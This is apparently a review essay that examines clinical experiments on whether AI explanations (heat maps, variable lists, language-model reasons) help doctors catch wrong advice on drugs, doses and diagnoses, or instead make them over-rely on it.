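The biased advice seriously reduced participants' accuracy, and the heat maps neither prevented this nor measurably added to it. Participants who saw heat maps with the biased advice were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw the biased advice alone (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a small loss, no effect or a useful gain. This result counts somewhat against the persuasion view, because the interval excludes a loss of more than about three points.

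Later papers sometimes fail to make this distinction clear. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) mentions the experiment in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency. It gives the 9.1-point drop with explanations but not the 11.3-point drop without them, so a reader could easily conclude that the explanations caused the drop.

### Wrong antidepressants

The study closest to everyday prescribing looked at how clinicians choose antidepressants. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe these drugs, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no advice, eight had a correct recommendation and four had a wrong one.

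Five specialists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The wrong recommendation was a drug they had rated poor, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It topped a list of five drugs, and the other four were reasonable. Every top recommendation came with favorable predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on the drug.

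The researchers simulated the AI's output and tested four kinds of support for it:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a list of four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
- prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia

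Each clinician saw a wrong recommendation once with each kind. Without any recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

| Average score | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they saw wrong recommendations with the four facts, significantly lower than without advice (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. But the score fell by 0.059 with the wrong recommendation alone and by 0.095 with the four facts added. The facts account for at most the 0.036 difference, which has a margin of error of about 0.07 if the answers are independent. The study therefore shows that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it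 is only weak evidence that one kind made things worse.

The results for right recommendations don't fit the persuasion view well. If the four facts had made the advice more convincing, they should also have raised scores when the advice was right, but the scores with and without them were nearly identical. One reason may be that many clinicians paid little attention to the AI, so explaining its advice had little effect. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

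Prescribing rules had the highest score when the recommendation was wrong. The rules included reasons to avoid particular drugs, which clinicians could check the recommendation against. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is what supporters of the error-catching view would predict.

### Misleading reasons for students who were guessing

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a trial with medical students. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group worked without AI, one read correct AI explanations, and one read explanations that the researchers designed to be plausible but wrong, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises.

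*Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives these results. The last row shows how often a student's wrong answer was the one that the misleading explanation promoted.

| | No AI | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that were the promoted option | 25% | 30% | 70% |

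An accuracy of 21% is about what students would get by guessing among five options. Their errors also fit guessing, which would spread wrong answers evenly over the four wrong options and put 25% of them on the promoted one, as in the group without AI. With four options per question, guessing would give 25% right answers and put a third of the errors on the promoted option. The students had finished their basic courses but had not started their main clinical rotations, so many of the questions were probably too hard for them.

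The misleading explanations had a strong effect on these students. The percentages imply that they chose the promoted option in about 64% of all their answers, compared with 20% in the group without AI. They were right in 9% of answers, which is what guessing among the other four options in the remaining 36% would produce. The explanations therefore seem to have steered students who didn't know the answer, and the trial provides little evidence about whether they could lead someone to abandon a right answer.

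The correct explanations had almost no effect, which is odd if fluent explanations persuade people whether the advice is right or wrong. If students had followed correct explanations as readily as misleading ones, they would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, not 23%. In an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note that learners may gain only shallow knowledge from fluent ready-made answers. That could explain why students learned little, but not why they failed to pick an answer that the explanation in front of them supported. The correct explanations may have discussed the topic without pointing clearly to one option, in which case they differed from the misleading ones in more than correctness. The journal released Solan's report before editing it, with a note that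 it might contain errors.

No group in the trial saw the wrong answer without reasons, so the 12-point loss is the combined effect of a wrong answer and a misleading argument for it. Some of the loss might have occurred if the AI had only named the wrong option. The confidence ratings are more informative about the explanations themselves. Students' confidence rose by about the same amount with correct and misleading explanations, although only the misleading ones changed their accuracy much.

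### The same wrong advice with and without reasons

Khanna and colleagues included the comparison that the student trial lacked. They recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital and gave each 15 cases in which one of five drugs was the right choice. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, a language model that was right 73.4% of the time on these questions, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw the model's reasons. All the students earned more for accurate answers.

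These students had answered 61.7% of ten similar questions correctly without AI, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy. When the AI was right, those who saw its reasons were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its recommendation, and when it was wrong, they were 4.9 points less accurate (p < 0.01 for both). The persuasion view predicts this pattern. Since both groups saw wrong advice, the lower accuracy is evidence that the explanations did harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, explanations had a clear effect only when the advice was right.

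The size of the effect is less certain. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The participants were also all students, though the paper often calls them physicians.

Explanations accounted for only a small part of the students' excessive trust in the AI. Khanna and colleagues calculated from the changes in the students' answers how accurate the students must have thought the AI was. With explanations, this implied accuracy was 88.2% in cases where the AI was right and 79.2% in cases where it was wrong, both above its true accuracy of 73%. But explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points on average, so students would have trusted the AI too much without them. The nine-point gap between right and wrong cases also shows that students who read the explanations still gave wrong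 advice less weight than right advice.

By these figures, an explanation that only persuades can still improve accuracy overall. It adds 6.3 points when the AI is right and subtracts 4.9 when the AI is wrong, so there is a net gain whenever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. At the AI's actual accuracy, the net gain is 3.3 points, or about 1.9 points with the figures in the other version. The benefit would disappear if each additional error did about 3.5 times as much harm as each additional right answer did good, which is plausible for anticoagulants because a wrong dose can kill.

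With an AI that is right 96% of the time, an additional error would have to do about 31 times as much harm to cancel the gain. This assumes that the two effects stay the same as the AI improves. They may change, because people who see fewer errors may check less.

Khanna and colleagues argue from their results that regulators should let developers withhold explanations in some cases. They estimate that this could raise the annual value of explanations worldwide from $1.82 billion to $2.59 billion. The estimate is little more than an illustration, because it applies the students' results on exam questions to 500 million diagnoses a year and assumes that each error costs $11,000.

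### True reasons for a wrong conclusion

When advice is partly wrong, most of its explanation may be true, as in the misleading explanation for the enoxaparin dose. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an explanation is correct but the advice is wrong, or the reverse.

Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays. The AI named a single finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. They thought they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the findings.

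The explanations also came from a working system, trained on real radiology reports. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct, on a seven-point scale. An explanation could score well even if the finding was wrong, for instance if it accurately described a shadow that had a different cause. The researchers then chose cases to cover the scale as evenly as possible and split them into four groups.

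| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right finding** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **Wrong finding** | Misleading | Revealing |

Text explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI, even when its advice was wrong. Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong but the text was relatively correct, they were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was less correct, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because they kept agreeing with the AI despite its poor reasons.

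Participants' responses to heat maps depended more on what the maps showed. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a heat map's correctness didn't match the finding's. But participants could also take a heat map that made no sense as a sign of an error. Among participants who correctly rejected a wrong finding, those with less correct heat maps rated them as more useful, which didn't happen with text explanations.

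The combination of text and heat map worked best when right findings came with more correct explanations and wrong findings with less correct ones. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than without an explanation. Elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 4.3 points from the combination. Seeing a region marked on the image may have helped participants check the text about it.

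Only the misleading cases provide direct evidence that text explanations are harmful. Across all wrong findings, participants with text were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both kinds of explanation and 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps, but Kayser and colleagues don't report a significant loss compared with no explanation. Some results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in matching cases remained significant.

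Participants ranked text explanations first and heat maps last, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. But text led them to accept more wrong findings, so their preferences were not a reliable guide to the quality of the explanations.

A plan that is wrong in only one component would often belong to the misleading group. If an AI correctly explains its diagnosis, choice of drug and follow-up, a doctor may therefore trust the dose too. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none scored the components of a plan separately. Researchers could test it by keeping the wrong dose and its explanation the same and varying whether the reasons for the other components are sound.

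### The objection that the explanations were poor

People who think explanations expose errors can reply that several of these experiments used explanations that gave clinicians little chance to find the error. The placebo explanation in the antidepressant experiment was designed to have no useful content. Teng and colleagues wrote their misleading explanations to hide the error, and gave them to students who mostly lacked the knowledge to find it. Such tests can show that bad explanations mislead people, but good explanations might still help.

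The objection applies less clearly to the biased X-ray models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although the AI was meant to detect pneumonia. A clinician could see on the heat map that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs. But to recognize the error, the clinician had to know that a heat map shows what influenced the AI, notice that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the rating was unreliable.

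Many participants were not prepared to do that. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A sentence such as "this rating is high mainly because the patient appears to be over 80" would have been much easier to use. An experiment comparing this sentence with the heat map could show whether the problem was the form of the explanation or the clinicians' reluctance to question the AI.

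The objection is weakest against the study by Khanna and colleagues, which used GPT-4o's own explanations of its recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack needed a drug for abnormal blood fats. The model gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation listed his test results next to the recommended levels and mentioned that fenofibrate is particularly effective for very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A student could check the numbers and consider the alternative. Such explanations still lowered accuracy when the recommendation was wrong.

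Better explanations might do more to expose errors, but hospitals can only use the explanations their systems produce. If those explanations look equally good for right and wrong advice, doctors can't use the quality of an explanation to decide whether to trust the advice. Whether they look equally good probably varies from system to system. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, the radiologists generally found much less correct information in the explanations of wrong findings, which was a useful signal for readers who could recognize it. Khanna and colleagues assume that a language model's explanations are just as persuasive when it is wrong, and this may be true for students even if a specialist would notice a difference.

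The claim that explanations persuade people whatever their content is therefore too strong. Participants responded to the quality of heat maps, and physicians using the dermatology assistant CORA usually kept their own right answer when they saw no support for CORA's wrong one. It is more defensible to say that explanations persuade readers who can't tell good reasons from bad ones. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a dermatology experiment in which a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with bad advice.

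## The view that explanations change little for trained clinicians

Physicians can compare an AI's answer with their own, which most lay people can't do. On the third view of explanations, this comparison largely determines how a trained clinician responds to advice, and the explanation adds little.

Suppose a doctor has already worked out that the woman with the thrombosis needs 70 mg of enoxaparin once daily. The doctor doesn't need an explanation if the AI recommends the same dose, and will reject a dose of 700 mg whatever the explanation. An explanation could matter only when the AI's dose is different but plausible, such as 70 mg twice daily. Even then, the doctor can turn to better sources, including the chart, the drug's label, a pharmacist and the patient.

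Some clinicians describe their own behavior this way. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study on HIV care, said they would probably open the explanation of a patient's risk rating only if the rating conflicted with their own impression. If most clinicians do this, they will leave most explanations unread, but they will read them when they disagree with the AI, which includes every case where they are right and the AI is wrong. The interview therefore only partly supports the view that explanations change little.

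Comparing the advice with one's own plan also can't reveal an error that both contain. A doctor who has forgotten about the ibuprofen will find that the AI's plan matches their own on this point and see no reason to look further.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

The main evidence for this view comes from research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection whose treatments include fluids and vasopressors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years of clinical experience. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 real patients' records and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour.

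The advice came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements, then recommends the doses it estimates will give patients in that group the best chance of survival.

Each doctor saw some patients' records with no advice and others with one of three additions: a graph of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that counted most in assigning the patient to a group. The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

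| | Other doctors' doses | AI's doses | AI's doses with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in fluid, mL/h | 70 (p = 0.872) | 90 (p = 0.002) | 85 (p = 0.007) |
| Average shift in vasopressor, mcg/kg/min | 0.04 (p = 0.201) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |
| Time per patient, seconds | 83 | 79 | 83 |

The shifts are relative to the doses that doctors chose without advice, which also took them 83 seconds per patient. The AI's doses changed what the doctors prescribed, but the explanation didn't change it any further. The explanation didn't measurably lengthen the decision either, so the doctors can't have studied it for long.

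The shift of 90 mL/h overstates the AI's influence, because the measure ignores direction. Two groups of doctors would choose somewhat different doses for the same patient even without advice, and the measure counts this difference as a shift. The shift of 70 mL/h with other doctors' doses could easily have arisen by chance.

The difference between 90 and 85 mL/h is also imprecise. If the standard deviations Nagendran and colleagues report (83 and 60 mL/h) describe variation across the study's 24 patients, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 40 mL/h. The explanation could therefore have had a moderate effect in either direction.

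### Influence without a right answer

Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or vasopressor for an individual patient with sepsis, so the experiment measured how much the advice changed doctors' doses, but not whether the changes improved treatment. If a doctor ignored the AI's dose, researchers couldn't tell whether the doctor had avoided an error or missed a better treatment. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated here because they require knowing whether the doctor or the AI was right.

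An explanation can also have a real effect that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose half the AI's doses were good and half were bad, and doctors without an explanation shifted their dose by 90 mL/h in both cases. If the explanation raised the shift to 110 mL/h for good doses and lowered it to 60 for bad ones, the average would be 85, the same as in the experiment. It would also be 85 if the explanation did the reverse, drawing doctors toward the bad doses. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that this kind of explanation makes all advice more persuasive, which would have raised the average. But they can't show whether it helps doctors tell good doses from bad ones.

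Two smaller studies compared clinicians' answers with a known correct answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric trainee to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed similar parts of images from the AI's training and marked the matching regions. The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. The estimate alone accounted for 85% of the improvement, and the further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

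Explanations had large effects on some participants, in opposite directions, even though the average barely moved. One participant agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate with explanations. The participants also had no training in judging age from an image by eye, so they were less expert at the task than their job titles suggest.

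The other study comes closer to prescribing. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 patients with those chosen by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and a list of the factors behind it. The improvement from adding the list was not statistically significant, and the more experienced clinicians' accuracy hardly changed at any stage. Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation.

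In both studies, participants saw the explanation only after judging the same cases twice, so practice could account for some of the small gains. He and colleagues also made faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the factors and their effects. These reduced or reversed the benefit of the AI's help, especially for the less experienced clinicians, so at least some participants were reading the explanations. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that doses got worse.

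### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Researchers can also plant doses so extreme that nearly all specialists would call them dangerous, even if they couldn't agree on the best dose. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) did this in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. They examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor), then saw the AI's recommendation on a large screen and could change their doses. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

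The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, to establish some trust in the system. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. In signal-detection terms, d′ is about 1.5 (0.95 + 0.55) and c is about −0.2, a slight bias toward stopping recommendations. Under the usual assumptions, doctors shown a safe and an unsafe recommendation side by side would identify the unsafe one about 86% of the time. Doctors may have been right to stop some of the safe recommendations, since a dose can be safe without being the best choice.

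The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, 92%, because it also counts doctors who didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This is reasonable, because the colleague would probably have intervened. But the abstract compares the 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped, which leaves out requests for a senior opinion. Doctors made such requests after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure is between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped a recommendation and asked for an opinion on it. Counting requests for both safe and unsafe recommendations would lower d′ from almost 2 to between 1.0 and 1.8.

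Many of these requests were also unrelated to the AI, since doctors wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. The share rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation, so unsafe advice did prompt some doctors to seek help.

The unsafe recommendations still affected what doctors prescribed. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, largely because the unsafe doses were far from normal practice. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some doctors may therefore have stopped the AI's dose but still moved their own dose toward it, which a count of stopped recommendations would miss. The doctors whose doses moved most after unsafe advice also tended to ask for help.

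These results probably show doctors at their best. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors had also just chosen their own doses, were under no time pressure, and had to answer a direct question about whether to intervene. They could miss subtler errors, such as a standard dose for a patient with weak kidneys, much more often. If such errors halved d′ and doctors still stopped 29% of safe recommendations, they would stop only 58% of unsafe ones.

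An unsafe recommendation could be wrong about the fluid, the vasopressor or both. But the doctors gave one verdict on the whole recommendation, so the 83% can't show how often they would have kept a sound dose of one and rejected a dangerous dose of the other.

### Where the doctors looked

Every doctor in the simulation saw explanations, so there is no comparison group to show whether the explanations affected the 83%. The researchers used eye-tracking glasses to look for indirect evidence. If doctors used explanations to find errors, they might look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

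In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted doctors' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen showed a recommended dose and four explanations at once: a sentence on how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most influential measurements, and three similar past cases. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on this screen after unsafe advice and 704 after safe advice. Most of the increase was on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues add that doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often after unsafe advice.

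This fits the idea that doctors recognized the unsafe doses by comparing them with their own. The evidence is weak, though, because only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated that this was too few to detect a real difference in attention to the explanations. Senior doctors made up 32% of this group, compared with 55% of all participants, so the evidence is weakest for the most experienced doctors. The doctors looked at each explanation between three and six times as much as they would have if their gaze had moved at random, so they did not ignore the explanations.

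A more serious problem is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, but it meant the text and charts contained no faulty step specific to the unsafe dose, so the experiment couldn't test the error-catching view.

### Accepting one part of a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, examined more closely how clinicians judge the separate parts of a recommendation by asking 24 of them to think aloud. The participants were intensive care physicians and advanced practice providers from one American hospital system. Each made decisions about four real patients, using a retrained version of the AI Clinician for three of them. For both fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

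The first patient came with no AI advice, the second with a one-sentence recommendation, and the third with a recommendation and a chart of the five variables that most influenced how the AI had classified the patient. The fourth came with a chart that ranked five possible treatments by the AI's rating and showed how often clinicians had chosen each. Participants chose the exact treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions. They would have matched it in 33% of cases without seeing it, so most of the agreement was probably not due to the AI. Each condition included only 24 decisions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the lack of difference between conditions is weak evidence that the charts had no effect.

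The participants' comments were more informative. The researchers found four patterns of response. The last column of this table applies them to the thrombosis plan, which the study did not test.

| Pattern | Participants | Response to the AI | Likely result with the thrombosis plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it | Avoids the AI's wrong dose, but gains nothing from its right components |
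| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted, changed or postponed parts of the advice | Can correct the dose and keep the rest, but may also keep the wrong part |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted the whole recommendation or overrode it | Takes the double dose, or discards the right components with it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation | May take the double dose, depending on which part they accept |

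Half the participants negotiated, and in 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI they agreed with it about fluids or vasopressors but not both. One accepted a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another accepted the vasopressor in principle but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Thinking aloud may have encouraged this, because people can approach a task differently when they describe their reasoning. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, which had a larger group, many physicians similarly chose a plan close to a poor one that the AI recommended.

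Of the four patterns, only negotiation reliably lets a clinician correct a wrong component and keep the right ones. However, a clinician who negotiates may still accept a wrong dose. One physician was willing to let the AI decide how much fluid to give once they agreed that the patient needed it, because that meant "one less decision". A doctor who treated the thrombosis plan this way would check the diagnosis and the drug, find both correct, and accept the double dose.

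Participants caught doses that looked strange to them. One rejected 75 mL of fluid over four hours as far less than they had ever ordered, and compared it to sprinkling water on the patient. But enoxaparin every 12 hours would not look strange to anyone who prescribes it often.

The three participants who accepted or overrode whole recommendations tended to accept them when they were unsure what to do. This is sensible if the AI is usually better than an uncertain doctor. But an uncertain doctor is less likely to notice that one component of the recommendation is wrong.

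The third view poorly describes the role of explanations for about half the participants. Those who negotiated used the charts more than others did. One had planned to restart a vasopressor but gave fluids instead after seeing on the chart of alternatives that few clinicians had restarted one. Another rejected a recommendation after finding no sensible reason in the chart of variables to prefer fluids over a vasopressor. The first participant moved closer to the AI's advice and the second moved further from it, so the two changes could cancel out in an average.

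The seven who ignored the AI fit the view much better. They usually had a firm plan already and criticized the recommendation without reconsidering it. To settle a disagreement with the AI, many participants wanted to examine the patient rather than read more about the model. Eleven of the 24 mentioned further bedside checks, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds.

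### Whether clinicians know what helps them

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to what they do, though hospitals and developers often ask for them. In the experiment with 86 doctors, those in training rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. Doctors in the eye-tracking study rated explanations much higher, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they looked at each. The participants who thought aloud rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of variables than with the recommendation alone, but they followed it no more often.

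Adherence to the AI's advice may not show whether doctors accurately rate how useful its explanations are. A useful explanation will make a doctor follow the AI less if it reveals a bad dose, but may make the doctor follow it more if it supports a good one. Even honest and accurate ratings could therefore have no correlation with adherence.

Comparing the ratings with improvement in accuracy is a better test, and it gave a different result. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more when they saw them (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error, p = 0.014). With ten participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss clinicians' judgments altogether, at least about whether an explanation has helped them.

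Clinicians may also praise an explanation because it matches what they already believed. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular specialists, many liked lists of influential variables because the lists matched their experience. One was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top, where they expected it. But an AI that ranks the right variable first could still recommend the wrong dose.

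### Lists of variables and clinical reasons

Most of these studies used lists of variables or values from the model, which differ greatly from the reasons a colleague would give. The AI Clinician's list shows why the system placed a patient in a particular group but doesn't explain why that group should receive a certain dose, so even a careful reader could not use it to check the dose. Sivaraman and colleagues found that their chart of variables helped participants decide how much weight to give the whole recommendation, but not which part of it to trust.

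The explanations puzzled some participants. One physician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the patient's central veins, but the chart instead listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Several doctors in the experiment with 86 participants also said that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

A clinical reason would be easier to check. If the AI's explanation for the higher vasopressor dose had been that the patient's blood pressure remained low despite fluids, clinicians could have seen on the monitor that this was false. None of the sepsis studies tested this kind of explanation.

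Some evidence suggests that clinical reasons influence clinicians more. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with a SHAP list of variables. Their trust in the system and satisfaction with it also correlated with acceptance, unlike the usefulness ratings in the sepsis research. This counts against the claim that trained clinicians ignore explanations in general. It doesn't show that clinical reasons help them catch errors, because the persuasion view also predicts greater acceptance.

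Developers may find it hard to give honest clinical reasons for the advice of a system like the AI Clinician. Such a system is promising because it could find patterns that doctors have missed, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that doctors may distrust explanations based on these patterns because they look implausible. Developers could add familiar medical reasons to make the advice more acceptable, but these might have little to do with how the system chose the dose.

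The simulated ward included one test of spoken arguments. After the doctors announced their decision on one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk them out of stopping it. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. The nurse's arguments were more about the technology and the law than the patient. A false but plausible claim about the patient, made before the doctors announced their decision, would have been a harder test.

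## Whether presenting the advice differently makes errors easier to catch

The experiments on explanations used very different displays. A list of variables from the AI Clinician gave doctors almost nothing to compare with the patient, whereas a doctor can check a sentence about the kidney threshold against a single test result. If this difference determines whether explanations work, each of the three views may be right about some displays, and they conflict less than they seem to.

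### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice to save effort. They could solve the problem themselves or check the advice, but both take effort, while accepting it unchecked takes none but risks a mistake. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if using it to check the advice takes clearly less work than solving the problem. In much of the earlier research, it didn't. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

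The researchers tested this argument with mazes. American crowd workers had to find the real exit among four, and an AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

| Change to the task | Effect on how often people followed wrong advice |
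|---|---|
| Drawing the path on a small maze (10 × 10) | No clear change |
| Drawing the path on a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Drawing the path on a large maze (50 × 50) | Fell |
| Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of drawing it | Rose |
| Coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Fell |

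The written directions contained the same information as the drawn path, but people who read them followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw no explanation. This matters for language models because their explanations are mostly text. The 0% result comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers.

Errors were also unusually easy to catch in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. A language model, by contrast, can support a wrong dose with a false statement about the patient, and the doctor then has to check another source to find the error.

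*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) extends the argument to explanations in general, claiming that they help people and AI do better together than either does alone only if they let people verify the answer. The paper compares 29 tasks from published experiments. In each of the five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations produced no such gain, or people did just as well with the AI's answer and a confidence score. The only medical task came from the sepsis study in which clinicians thought aloud.

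This pattern supports the argument, but Fok classified the explanations after the results were known. Mazes and trivia questions also differ from medical decisions in that they have one certain answer and need little expertise.

### A wrong dose and a missing warning

A doctor can quickly check the enoxaparin dose against the patient's creatinine clearance and the drug's label. The label also gives the adjusted dose, so a doctor who finds the error can correct it immediately. This is an advantage over many other tasks, where someone who rejects the AI's answer still has to work out the correct one.

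The maze results suggest that an explanation would add little in the easiest version of the thrombosis case, where the clearance of 24 mL/min appears next to the prescription. It should help more when the record gives only the blood creatinine, because an explanation that showed the calculated clearance beside the threshold of 30 mL/min would save the doctor a calculation. Researchers could test this by using the same wrong dose and explanation with both versions of the record.

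At the cancer assistant's error rate, a clinician who spent 30 seconds checking each item would need about 12 minutes to find one error. Many clinicians would skip the checks on routine items, which can be sensible if the likely errors are minor. Fok argues that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand, because following a far more accurate adviser is a good strategy even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. However, a rare error with an anticoagulant can do enough harm to justify checking every time.

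The ibuprofen problem is harder to catch because the plan contains no statement about it to verify. The doctor would have to go through the medication list separately, as they would without the AI.

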